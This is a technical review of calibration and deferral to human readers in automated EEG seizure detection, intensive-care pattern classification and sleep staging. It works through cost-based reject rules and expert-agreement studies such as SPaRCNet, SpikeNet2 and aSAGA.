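The usual rule for deciding whether to send a segment to a human reader comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the rule as assigning a penalty to a correct label (usually zero), a higher penalty to a wrong one, and a penalty between the two to human review. The system keeps the automatic label only if its expected penalty is below the penalty for review.

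Seizure detection needs two error costs, because missing a seizure is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a missed seizure costs 20, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.5, and assume for now that the reader is always right. If a segment has a seizure probability of p, the expected costs are

- label "no seizure": 20p
- label "seizure": 1 − p
- review: 0.5

A segment should go to the human reader when its probability of seizure, p, is between 0.025 and 0.5. Review has a lower expected loss than labeling the segment "no seizure" when p is above 0.025, and a lower expected loss than labeling it "seizure" when p is below 0.5.

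| Seizure probability | Cost of "no seizure" | Cost of "seizure" | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.5 | "No seizure" |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.5 | Review |
| 0.30 | 6.0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | Review |
| 0.70 | 14.0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | "Seizure" |

Human review prevents the most expected harm at a seizure probability of 1/21, or about 0.048, where either label would carry the same expected harm. Review is therefore most useful for segments that a calibrated detector would label "no seizure" with about 95% confidence.

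This means that small calibration errors can raise costs substantially when the predicted seizure probability is low. If a detector gives 1,000 segments a seizure probability of 0.01, dismissing them all would be expected to miss 10 seizure segments and cost 200, less than the 500 for reading them. But if the true probability is 0.04, dismissing them misses 40 and costs 800. The detector's confidence in "no seizure" is then 0.99 and its accuracy 0.96, a gap that would add at most 0.03 to the expected calibration error (ECE).

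*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold a probability lies. Large calibration errors can therefore be harmless if they don't move the probability across the threshold. If a detector gives 0.15 when the true probability is 0.40, it is badly calibrated, but the segment goes to the reader either way.

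A developer could therefore skip calibration and set the thresholds directly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work that found Chow's rule did badly when the probability estimates were substantially wrong, and that proposed separate thresholds for each class. For seizures, the developer would try pairs of thresholds on labelled recordings and keep the pair with the lowest total penalty for errors and reviews. But that pair would suit only one set of penalties and one mix of patients. A hospital that is short of readers, and so assigns a higher penalty to each review, would have to repeat the search. With calibrated probabilities, it could calculate the new thresholds from the formulas above.

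### Fixed cut-offs and fixed shares

Many deferral schemes go by confidence alone and ignore the consequences of deferring or not deferring. Some send the reader every segment below a fixed confidence, such as 0.9, and others send a fixed share of segments, such as the least certain 20%.

With two classes, temperature scaling changes only which segments fall below a fixed cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.9 and the temperature is 2, segments with a raw confidence between 0.9 and 0.988 also go to the reader. This could add a lot of EEG for a detector like the Icelandic one, which gave most segments a confidence above 0.9.

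*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the broader point that a correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores does not change the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two classes, but the gains are small. A substantial improvement requires a score that ranks the cases differently.

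The base-rate correction for balanced training keeps segments in order of seizure probability but changes which ones are close to 0.5, so the least certain 20% can be quite different segments before and after it. If 5% of segments are seizures, a raw probability of 0.95, which looked fairly certain, becomes 0.50, the most uncertain value possible. A raw 0.50 becomes 0.05, which is a fairly confident "no seizure".

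Choosing segments by confidence also works poorly when one error is much worse than the other. Seizure probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97 both mean 97% confidence, but in the cost example only the first segment needs a reader. A confidence cut-off would have to be above 0.97 to catch that segment, and would then also send the reader nearly every segment labelled as a seizure. A hospital could instead rank segments by how much a review is expected to save, but this ranking depends on the probabilities themselves, so even a fixed-share rule would then need calibration. Reviewing a fixed share also means as much reading on a quiet night as on one full of seizures.

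### When the reader also makes mistakes

Suppose the reader misses a share m of the seizures and wrongly reports a seizure in a share f of the other segments. The expected cost of review is then

0.5 + 20·m·p + f·(1 − p)

If the reader misses 10% of seizures and has a false alarm rate of 5%, review is worthwhile for seizure probabilities from 0.030 to 0.15, instead of 0.025 to 0.5. The upper limit falls so far because the reader can now dismiss a real seizure that the detector had found. Above 0.15, it is better to accept the alarm without review. If the reader missed more than about 42% of seizures, with the same false alarm rate, review would never be worthwhile.

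Experienced readers miss some seizures. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared software with human reviewers at detecting prolonged seizure activity in 604 EEGs. Judged against the majority of their colleagues, individual reviewers were less sensitive than the software but raised fewer false alarms. The sensitivity figures are based on very few positive recordings. For deferral, the relevant m and f are also the reader's error rates on the segments the detector was uncertain about, which are probably higher than the reader's average rates.

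### A detector that defers a quarter of its segments

Seoni and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino built deferral into the children's seizure detector described in the previous section. They chose 17 patients, who had 103 seizures in total, from a public collection recorded in Boston. They used 13 patients for training, two for validation and two for testing.

Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the class probabilities from ten Monte Carlo dropout runs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

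H = −(1/log C) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

C is the number of classes, here two. The entropy H is 1 when both classes have a probability of 0.5, and 0 when one of them is certain. With two classes, entropy rises steadily as confidence falls, so any entropy cut-off is equivalent to a confidence cut-off. Their entropy cut-off of 0.72 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.80.

They picked the cut-off on the validation patients by maximizing

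U = accuracy × coverage^0.10

where accuracy counts only the segments that the detector keeps. The small exponent makes reading time cheap. Halving the coverage lowers U by about 7%, so it is worth doing for any larger relative gain in accuracy. The formula also treats a missed seizure and a false alarm as equally bad.

The table shows the test results for three dropout rates. The numbers of errors follow from the published percentages.

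| Dropout rate | Reason for choosing it | Equivalent confidence cut-off | Segments kept | Accuracy on kept segments | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline, no deferral | None | 314 (100%) | 91.7% | 26 |
| 1% | Best separation of errors | 0.83 | About 226 (72%) | 99.6% | 1 |
| 10% | Compromise | 0.80 | About 232 (74%) | 99.6% | 1 |
| 30% | Lowest ECE | 0.82 | About 217 (69%) | 98.9% | 2 |

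Without deferral, the detector missed 13% of the seizure segments. With deferral, it missed none among the kept segments at any of the three settings. At the compromise setting, its only error on the kept segments was a false alarm.

The setting with the lowest ECE kept the fewest segments and made the most errors on them. This fits the argument that good calibration and good separation of errors are different goals, but the comparison is weak evidence because it rests on about 15 segments and one extra error. The compromise setting's advantage over the 1% setting is only five segments. The pattern across all the dropout rates in the validation data, described in the previous section, is better evidence.

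The 91.7% and 99.6% figures also come from different sets of segments. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026), a study of defibrillators, notes that a classifier can always look better if it leaves difficult cases unlabelled. Seoni and colleagues advise caution in comparing their figure with those of detectors that label every segment.

The accuracy gained from human review depends on the reader. At the compromise setting, about 82 of the 314 segments go to review. The detector's labels would be wrong for roughly 30% of these, which accounts for nearly all of its mistakes. A perfect reader would raise accuracy over all 314 segments to 99.7%. A reader who is right on 90% of the reviewed segments would raise it to about 97%, and one who is right on 70% would leave it at about 92%, the same as without review.

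### From 314 segments to a ward

The test is very small, covering one child listed under two case numbers, whose seizure segments add up to about ten and a half minutes of EEG. Even if the 232 kept segments were independent, one error among them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.4%. They are not independent, because many are neighbouring pieces of the same seizure. With only one child, the test also cannot show how much the result would vary between children.

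The test left out the moments around a seizure's start and end. On a ward, the detector would have to label these too, and they are where a reader's help is most likely to be needed. Seoni and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that labelling segments one at a time does not guarantee that the detector finds whole seizures.

A day of EEG contains 21,600 four-second segments. If the detector deferred 26% of them, someone would have to read more than six hours of signal per patient per day. The real share could be much lower, since most of a long recording is uneventful, or higher if movement and loose electrodes make the detector uncertain. The one false alarm came from 157 non-seizure segments. At that rate, a seizure-free day would produce about 138 false alarms, all above the confidence cut-off and so never reviewed. Because this estimate is based on a single event, it could easily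 be several times too high or too low.

The cut-off would also mean something different where seizures are rarer. Even if the detector is well calibrated on its own data, where half the segments are seizures, a seizure label with a confidence of 0.80 is right only about 17% of the time when 5% of segments are seizures, yet no human reader reviews it.

Mohammadi and Zarei ran a small network called EEGNet on 983 hours of continuous recordings from the same Boston collection. It detected 76% of the seizures but raised 74 false alarms a day, and only about 5% of its alarms were real. EEGNet differs from the Turin network and was trained on another hospital's recordings, so the gap between the two results has several causes. When Mohammadi and Zarei repeated the analysis with dropout switched on, an average of 95% to 100% of the runs repeated EEGNet's false alarms, depending on the data set,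 compared with 76% for a much larger detector. A rule that defers segments on which the runs disagree would therefore have left most of EEGNet's false alarms in place. Mohammadi and Zarei recommend validating a detector's uncertainty before relying on it to defer cases.

### How much reading finds nearly every seizure

In *Classification with a Deferral Option and Low-Trust Filtering for Automated Seizure Detection*, Becker, Vandecasteele and colleagues (2021) used far more natural data. Their recordings covered about 220 days of EEG from electrodes behind the ears of 54 patients and included 114 seizures. A neurologist needs one to two hours to read a 24-hour EEG, so they aimed to find almost every seizure while having the neurologist read only part of the recording.

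Their detector is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes and scores each 2-second segment by its distance from that boundary. They sent recordings to the reader in stretches of at least 5 minutes. Every stretch in which the detector had flagged a seizure went to the reader automatically, so only "no seizure" labels could stand without review. They ranked the remaining stretches by the average confidence of the least certain 5% of the 2-second segments in each, so that minutes of clear signal could not mask a brief uncertain passage.

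| Training data for the detector | Seizures found without a reader | False alarms per day without a reader | Share of EEG to read for about 90% of seizures | For 99% | For 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clearest 10 seconds of each seizure | 64.1% | 2.9 | 11% | 36% | 50% |
| Whole seizures | 83.0% | 17.2 | 9% | 38% | 62% |

The ranking clearly helped. For the first detector, reading the flagged stretches plus a random selection of the rest, 36% of the recording in all, would have found about 77% of the seizures, compared with 99% when the ranking was used to select the rest. If reading time is proportional to the length of the EEG, reading 36% to 38% of a day's recording takes 20 to 45 minutes.

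Borovac and colleagues cite this result as an accuracy of 99%, but the figure is the share of seizures found. Accuracy would be of little use here because there were only 114 seizures in 220 days, so a program that never reported a seizure would be right for more than 99% of the 5-minute stretches.

The 99% also comes from a simulation. Nobody read the deferred stretches, and Becker and colleagues assumed that the reader would make no mistakes. They counted only seizures that the neurologist could see in the behind-the-ear channels, which were 63% of all the seizures in the study. They chose the least certain 5% after comparing several values on the same recordings, and a hospital would not know in advance that 36% was the right amount to read. The difference between 99% and 100% is a single seizure. They estimate that the share to read would have to fall to 5–10% before the method was practical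 in a clinic.

Becker and colleagues also calibrated the distances, using temperature scaling to convert them to probabilities. The results were the same as with the raw distances, as expected for a scheme that defers a fixed share of segments.

Ranking segments by a different score, the "trust score", did help. This score does not use the classifier's confidence. It is the segment's distance to the nearest training example of the other class, divided by its distance to the nearest example of the predicted class, so a low score means that the segment is unusual for its predicted label. Trust scores and classifier confidence ranked segments very differently, with rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.17. They were about equally good at finding missed seizures, but trust scores were better at finding false alarms. Ignoring the 2-second segments with the lowest trust scores cut daily false alarms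 by 21% to 43%, while the share of seizures found fell little and in one case rose. Filtering by the classifier's confidence instead nearly doubled false alarms, from 2.9 to 5.4 a day for one detector and from 17.2 to 31.6 for the other.

### What real readers do

Neither the Turin study nor Becker and colleagues measured how long people take to read the deferred segments. These are the hard ones, so a detector that handles 74% of the segments will probably save less than 74% of the reading time. For comparison, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software tagged 56.7% of the screening examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them, taking an average of 39 seconds, compared with 67 seconds for the others. At those speeds, skipping the tagged examinations would save about 43% of the reading time. The saving might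 be larger in practice, because seeing the tag may have led radiologists to read faster.

NICE, which advises the health service in England, found one small study suggesting that software shortens EEG review. In its draft guidance, NICE says it is uncertain whether the time saved would be meaningful in practice.

Deferral can also change how people judge a case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 259 clinicians, who decided on treatment for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. The clinicians first judged three written cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. For a random half of the clinicians, the model withheld its doubtful predictions and showed a message saying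 that it deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the deferral was close to ideal. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct.

| On the predictions marked for withholding | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
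| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had on their own. The difference between 62% and 55% accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The clinicians had acknowledged beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean the condition was absent, or that the displayed predictions may have drawn attention away from the withheld one. Missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the rest, but the study was too small to test that difference.

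Deferral may work better in seizure review, where the reader answers only one question about each segment and has no other predictions to distract them. In an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment with a similarly simple task, deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Readers also know that an EEG segment was deferred because something about it was unclear. Borovac and colleagues nevertheless warn that confidence values on an EEG monitor could confuse its users, and call for a study of how to present them.

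In the cost example, suppose an EEG reader had a false alarm rate of 5% and missed 31% of the seizures in difficult segments. Review would be worthwhile for segments with a seizure probability between 0.040 and 0.063. If telling the reader that the software had deferred raised the share of missed seizures to 42%, that range would almost disappear, leaving only probabilities between 0.047 and 0.048.

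## Seizure-like patterns in intensive care, where experts disagree

An EEG from an intensive care patient often contains activity that is neither clearly a seizure nor clearly harmless. Periodic discharges are sharp waves that repeat at roughly regular intervals, with a gap between them. Rhythmic delta activity is a run of slow waves, up to four a second, with no gaps. Either can be lateralized, meaning mainly over one side of the brain, or generalized, meaning over both, which gives four patterns. These patterns blend into seizures and into one another. They can injure the brain if they last, and can be early signs of complications such as epilepsy after a head injury.

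*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* describes the risks of misdiagnosing prolonged seizure activity. A false diagnosis can lead doctors to escalate treatment harmfully, while a missed one can let the seizures become resistant to drugs and cause avoidable brain damage.

Experts often disagree about which diagnosis is right. In that study, five reviewers read all 604 recordings. When the majority of three reviewers decided, the number of patients with status epilepticus ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three they were. A majority of all the available reviewers found eight cases, but on six of these fewer than 80% of them agreed. One reviewer identified a single case out of the eight and raised no false alarms. Another identified all eight and also flagged 14% of the other recordings. (Ceribell, which makes the software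 and the recording device, has staff among the authors.)

### Probability as a share of expert votes

Usually no later test can settle whether a ten-second EEG segment contained a seizure. A seizure probability can still have a clear meaning if it is defined as the share of qualified experts who would label the segment a seizure. A probability of 0.6 then means that 60% of them would.

The share of experts who would call a segment a seizure differs from the probability that the majority label is "seizure". Suppose 60% of all experts would call a segment a seizure, and a hospital picks some of them at random to vote yes or no. The chance of a seizure majority is 65% with a panel of three, 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. A model's confidence in the majority label should therefore rise with the size of the panel, even though expert opinion has not changed.

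### SPaRCNet and its 20 experts

*Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes SPaRCNet, a network that sorts ten-second segments into seizures, the four patterns above and "other". The team used a large panel of experts to train and test it, collecting labels for 50,697 segments from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. They compared the network with 20 experts who had specialist training and had each labelled at least 1,000 segments. At least ten of these experts labelled each test segment, and none of the 761 test patients appeared in the training data.

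In these results, vote shares differ widely from majority labels. "Seizure" was the panel's most common label for only 1.5% of test segments. The average expert gave that label to 52% of these segments and to 7% of the rest, or about 8 of the 15 majority seizures and 69 of the other 985 segments in every 1,000. The average expert therefore labels nearly 8% of segments as seizures, five times the majority's rate, and the majority agrees with only about one in ten of those labels. Averaging the experts' individual precision figures gives a higher value, 17%. A model calibrated to the majority label would give an average seizure probability of 1.5%, while one calibrated to the vote share would average nearly 8%.

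Jing and colleagues measured calibration against the vote share. Their supplement, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity*, explains the method. For each pattern, they sorted the segments into five bins by the share of experts who chose that label. They then checked how often a given expert chose it in each bin. An expert with typical habits would label about half of the segments in the middle bin as that pattern. To summarize an expert's habits, they fitted a curve with one adjustable number, θ:

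ŷ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = log(x/(1 − x)) + θ

Here x is the panel's vote share and ŷ(x) is how often the expert gives the label. If θ is zero, the two are equal. A positive θ means that the expert over-calls the pattern, and a negative θ means under-calling. The calibration index is the area between this curve and the diagonal, as a percentage of the largest possible area, 0.5:

c = 100 · ∫₀¹ (ŷ(x) − x) dx / 0.5

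An expert who never used a label would score −100 for it, and one who always used it would score 100. For seizures, the 20 experts averaged −7 but ranged from −64 to 24. On segments that half the panel would call seizures, an expert scoring −64 would use the label about 10% of the time, and one scoring 24 would use it about 68%. For generalized rhythmic delta activity, the same calculation gives 9% to 93%.

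| Pattern | Share of test segments | Experts' calibration index, mean (range) | Experts with worse calibration than SPaRCNet | Experts below SPaRCNet's ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 1.5% | −7 (−64 to 24) | 95% | 45% |
| Lateralized periodic discharges | 21.2% | −4 (−61 to 35) | 100% | 20% |
| Generalized periodic discharges | 27.2% | −1 (−55 to 47) | 95% | 50% |
| Lateralized rhythmic delta activity | 16.6% | −7 (−65 to 33) | 100% | 75% |
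| Generalized rhythmic delta activity | 14.2% | −3 (−65 to 71) | 100% | 55% |
| Other | 19.2% | −11 (−94 to 58) | 80% | 40% |

### Better calibrated than more skilled readers

The last two columns seem to conflict. For seizures, SPaRCNet was better calibrated than 19 of the 20 experts, yet 11 experts were better at telling seizures from other activity.

A ROC curve plots the share of seizures a model finds against the share of other segments it wrongly flags, at every threshold its developers could set. An expert's labels give only one point on the same plot. If that point lies above the model's curve, the expert finds more seizures than the model would at the same false alarm rate.

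Suppose a cautious expert finds 40% of seizures with a false alarm rate of 1%, while the model would find only 30% at that rate. The expert is the better reader but, being cautious, rarely says "seizure" when colleagues are evenly split, which gives a strongly negative calibration index. The model can have an index near zero if its threshold is close to the panel's average. The expert could improve the index by becoming less strict, without getting any better at reading EEGs.

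A companion study of 30 experts from 18 institutions suggests that such differences in strictness are common. Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, found that two experts gave the same label 52% of the time and an expert matched the group's consensus 65% of the time. A single ROC curve explained about 95% of the variation in the experts' rates of hits and false alarms. Jing and colleagues conclude that the experts differ mostly in their thresholds and much less in skill.

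This helps to explain SPaRCNet's calibration result. A model trained on labels from many experts tends towards the panel's average threshold, while most individual experts are stricter or more lenient. The developers also tuned SPaRCNet towards the panel. Choosing the most probable label worked well for most patterns but gave poor calibration for "other", so they let the model output its second most probable label when the top two probabilities were close. To set the cut-offs, they searched 10,000 random sets for the one that best matched the experts' agreement with one another on the training data. The experts had no comparable chance to adjust their thresholds.

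The finding about thresholds is limited, because two experts could have the same hit and false alarm rates and still flag different segments. In *Noise in the diagnosis of epilepsy by experts*, Nascimento, McLaren and colleagues (2026) separated differences in threshold from differences over particular cases by asking 20 epilepsy specialists to diagnose the same 50 patients twice, at least 30 days apart. Before the experts saw any test results, differences in their general readiness to diagnose epilepsy were the largest source of unwanted variation, at 23% of the total. After they saw a short piece of EEG and any brain scan findings, the largest source was their individual reactions to particular cases, at 24%. The experts were diagnosing patients, so these percentages may not apply to ten-second segments, but they suggest that adjusting each reader's threshold would leave much of the disagreement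 in place. Averaging several readers' judgments would reduce both kinds of variation.

Harid (2022) found that more experienced readers were better at identifying spikes, the brief sharp discharges that help doctors diagnose epilepsy. The median AUROC was 0.735 for novices, 0.852 for experienced non-experts and 0.891 for experts.

### A test of labels, with the probabilities left out

SPaRCNet's calibration result does not show that its probabilities are accurate, because Jing and colleagues scored only a single label for each segment. They converted the network's output into labels to compare it with people, who gave no probabilities. A program that always reproduced the majority's yes-or-no answer would have a calibration index of zero, because its curve would be too low below a vote share of 50% and too high above it by the same amount. Yet its output would show no uncertainty, even on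 segments where the experts split six to four. A hospital that wants to send uncertain segments to a reader needs a test that compares the model's probabilities directly with the vote shares.

The training method is another reason to doubt that the probabilities match vote shares. For segments that experts had labelled, the developers used only the majority label as the training target, so a six-to-four vote counted the same as a unanimous one. They used vote shares as targets only for an extra set of segments, where they had filled in missing votes from similar EEG.

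When experts range from −64 to 24, a model can beat 95% of them and still noticeably over-call or under-call.

The test had other limits:

- All the recordings came from one hospital, so it is unclear how well the network would match readers or patients elsewhere.
- The experts did not label each of the 35,740 test segments separately. They labelled 9,129 segments across the training and test sets, and the team copied each label to neighbouring segments where the signal looked unchanged, which gave 71,982 in total. If the team copied seizure labels at the average rate, the 549 seizure segments in the test come from only about 70 that the experts labelled.
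- About four-fifths of the test segments contained a seizure or one of the four patterns, far more than in most recordings. Jing and colleagues say that their data do not allow them to report false alarms per hour.

A model that matched the panel perfectly would also repeat its mistakes. The 50 patients in the study by Nascimento and colleagues had a diagnosis confirmed by video and EEG monitoring or by at least six months of follow-up. In 11 cases, most of the experts' answers contradicted the confirmed diagnosis. For one patient with epilepsy, 90% of the answers were "no epilepsy". The researchers deliberately included cases that they expected most experts to get wrong, so the proportion of 11 in 50 does not apply to ordinary patients, but the results show that a vote share of 0.9 is not the same as a 90% chance of being right.

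A small trial tested whether SPaRCNet could speed up reading. The software sorted each of 15 recordings, most of them about 12 hours long, into 50 groups of similar segments, and one expert checked the label on each group. This took an average of 2.1 minutes per recording. For comparison, Zhou, Sergeeva and colleagues (2026), in *Recasting Visual Language Models as EEG Foundation Models for Clinical Neurodiagnostics*, cite an average of 38 minutes for reading 24 hours of EEG page by page. The trial did not measure how many seizures the expert missed.

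### SpikeNet2 and later models

The same research group took a similar approach to detecting spikes. Li, Goldenholz and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales*, trained a network called SpikeNet2 on events labelled by 24 experts. They ran an early version on recordings without spikes and retrained it on its false alarms, repeating this for 11 rounds. At a sensitivity of 90%, the final network raised nine false alarms an hour, compared with 52 for the older SpikeNet1.

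Compared with the experts, SpikeNet2 again did better on calibration than on discrimination. None of the experts was better calibrated, but 44% of them had points above its ROC curve. With so few experts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

The group also tested SpikeNet2 on recordings from a separate study of adults with newly diagnosed epilepsy.

| Test data | SpikeNet2 AUROC | SpikeNet1 AUROC | SpikeNet2 calibration error |
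|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hospitals where the group trained it | 0.973 | 0.760 | 0.02 |
| Separate epilepsy study | 0.942 | 0.979 | 0.065 |

SpikeNet2's calibration error more than tripled on the outside data. It was still lower than SpikeNet1's, even though SpikeNet1 ranked those events better. A hospital choosing between the two would therefore need to decide whether it wanted better ranking or more accurate probabilities.

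An error of 0.02 is hard to interpret because calibration error is described in two ways. Li and colleagues describe theirs as a Brier score, which averages squared differences, so 0.02 would correspond to a typical gap of about 14 percentage points and 0.065 to about 25. Mass General describes the calibration error for the first SpikeNet as the average distance from the diagonal, so 0.02 would mean a gap of only two percentage points. Neither figure is directly comparable with the expected calibration errors in earlier sections.

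The outside test was also easier than clinical use because it excluded many of the events for which an intermediate probability would have been most useful. Three experts reviewed each recording, and the researchers left out events on which the vote was ambiguous and took the non-spikes from stretches that no expert had marked. Spikes made up half of the remaining 3,296 events, so the test does not show how accurate the probabilities would be in a recording where spikes are rare.

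Newer work on the intensive care patterns concentrates on discrimination. *An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage* (2025) presents VIPEEGNet, which sorts segments into the same six classes as SPaRCNet. Its AUROC was 0.972 for seizures and between 0.930 and 0.972 for the other classes. The paper's figures also suggest how much the apparent quality of expert labels depends on the panel. Where seven or fewer experts had voted on a segment, individual votes identified 87.5% of the consensus seizures, and 96.9% of the votes for "seizure" matched the consensus. Where ten or more had voted, these figures were 60.6% and 51.8%. Each vote has more influence on the consensus of a small panel, which makes experts appear to agree with it more, but the two groups contain different segments, so panel size may not be the only cause.

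Zhou and colleagues tested how well general models that interpret images and text could learn to read EEGs shown as pictures. On the SPaRCNet data, they gave each model only 64 labelled examples per class. LaBraM, an EEG foundation model, scored best, with a balanced accuracy (the average share of correct labels across the six classes) of 0.376, compared with 0.167 for guessing. The image-and-text model Qwen3-VL improved from 0.217 to 0.350 after training on a related EEG task, while the same extra training lowered LaBraM's score to 0.238. They report only balanced accuracy for these data, so the results do not show whether either model's confidence would match the experts' votes.

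## Sleep staging and the choice of which epochs to review

Sleep scorers disagree with one another, much as EEG readers in intensive care do, and they have more to label. A night's recording holds roughly 1,000 epochs of 30 seconds. For each epoch, a sleep technologist checks the EEG, eye movements and chin muscle tone, then picks one of the five stages under the rules of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. The three non-REM stages range from drowsiness at sleep onset (N1) through N2 to deep sleep with large slow waves (N3). The finished chart, called a hypnogram, shows one stage per epoch but not how close each decision was.

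### A probability for every stage

A hypnodensity replaces the single stage assigned to an epoch with five probabilities, one for each stage, that add up to 1. Several scorers can produce one by labelling the same night separately, and each stage's probability is the share of scorers who chose it. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* (Anderer, Ross and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an epoch that seven of 12 experts scored as N2, four as N1 and one as wakefulness. Its hypnodensity is 0.58 for N2, 0.33 for N1 and 0.08 for wakefulness.

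The softmax output of a neural network has the same form, so software can draw a hypnodensity without a panel. In *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) compared hypnodensities from software with those from panels on 95 recordings from three collections, scored by six, nine and 12 technologists. Philips made the software, Somnolyzer, and employed six of the nine authors.

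All six scorers agreed on 46% of epochs in one collection, all nine on 38% in another, and all 12 on 32% in the last. The percentage of unanimous epochs fell with the number of scorers, x, roughly as 98·x^(−0.44), which predicts that less than a quarter of epochs would be unanimous with 24 scorers.

Bakker and colleagues used an intraclass correlation to compare the software's probabilities with the vote shares. This measure equals 1 when two sets of values are identical and drops if one set runs higher than the other. The overall correlation was 0.91 in all three collections. Agreement was highest for REM sleep (0.96 to 0.97) and lowest for N1 (0.72 to 0.74).

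This is a better test of probabilities than SPaRCNet's, which scored only labels, but it is less informative than a calibration curve. In most epochs, at least some stages have a probability near zero in both hypnodensities, and these easy matches raise the coefficient. A single coefficient also can't show whether 40% of scorers choose N1 when the software gives N1 a probability of 0.4, which a reviewer would want to know.

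The probabilities also matter for the totals in a sleep report. For one patient in the overview by Anderer and colleagues, scorers' totals for N1 ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes, with an average of 78. A hypnogram based on the majority vote gave only 62 minutes, because N1 often comes second in the vote, whereas adding up the N1 probabilities over the night gives 78. A calibrated hypnodensity can therefore give better totals than the labels taken from it.

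### Uncertainty with more than two classes

For a seizure detector with two classes, any sensible measure of uncertainty puts the segments in the same order. With five stages the measures can disagree. Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, compared five of them in a system called aSAGA, which marks uncertain epochs as "grey areas" for a technologist to check. One measure is the coefficient of unalikeability:

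U = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of stage i. If the probabilities are vote shares, U is the chance that two votes drawn at random (with the same vote allowed twice) name different stages. Another is the entropy from the Turin seizure study, here in bits and unscaled:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For the epoch that split the 12 experts, U = 1 − (0.340 + 0.111 + 0.007) = 0.54 and H = 0.454 + 0.528 + 0.299 = 1.28 bits. Rusanen and colleagues use the scaled version of H, which is 0.55 for this epoch. The table adds two invented epochs.

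| Epoch | Stage probabilities | Confidence | U | H (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve experts | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.28 |
| Two-way split | 0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Clear favourite, scattered rest | 0.70, then 0.075 four times | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1.48 |

If the probabilities are calibrated, the label is wrong 45% of the time for the two-way split and 30% of the time for the clear favourite. Yet entropy is much higher for the clear favourite, because the remaining probability is scattered over stages that are unlikely to be right. This fits the aSAGA results, in which entropy was less useful for finding errors than measures based on the top one or two probabilities, at least when the grey areas covered between 10% and 75% of the data.

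### Reviewing 40% of the night

aSAGA is a convolutional neural network trained on 710 clinical recordings from a hospital in Brisbane. It reads one channel at a time, either EEG or eye movements, and averages the stage probabilities over all the channels. The main test of its grey areas used 56 patients with obstructive sleep apnea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Five technologists had scored each night, and aSAGA matched their majority on 82% of epochs.

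Rusanen and colleagues marked the least certain 40% of epochs as grey, and these contained over 80% of aSAGA's disagreements with the majority. A random 40% would have contained 40% of them. The average night had 968 epochs, of which aSAGA labelled about 174 differently from the majority. At a capture rate of exactly 80%, a technologist would review 387 epochs, which would contain about 139 of the disagreements, and the other 35 would go unreviewed. Of the unreviewed labels, 94% would match the majority.

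Nearly two-thirds of the reviewed epochs would already have the majority's label, so reviewing them would change nothing. The calculation also assumes that the technologist always agrees with the majority.

### The same threshold at home

Fifty people then recorded their own sleep at home for one night, using electrodes on the forehead and around the eyes. Ten technologists from seven centres scored each night. Rusanen and colleagues calculated U from aSAGA's probabilities and again from the ten scorers' vote shares, and in both cases marked an epoch as grey if U was above 0.6. The median share of grey epochs per night was 10.3% using the model's probabilities and 2.4% using the scorers' votes. On a night of about 780 epochs, that is 80 epochs to review instead of 19.

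If the model's probabilities had matched the vote shares, the two figures would have been about the same. Rusanen and colleagues suspect a calibration problem, because the network was trained on recordings from standard electrodes rather than forehead electrodes. If they are right, a technologist who relied on the threshold would have four times as many epochs to review, even though the sleep was no harder to score.

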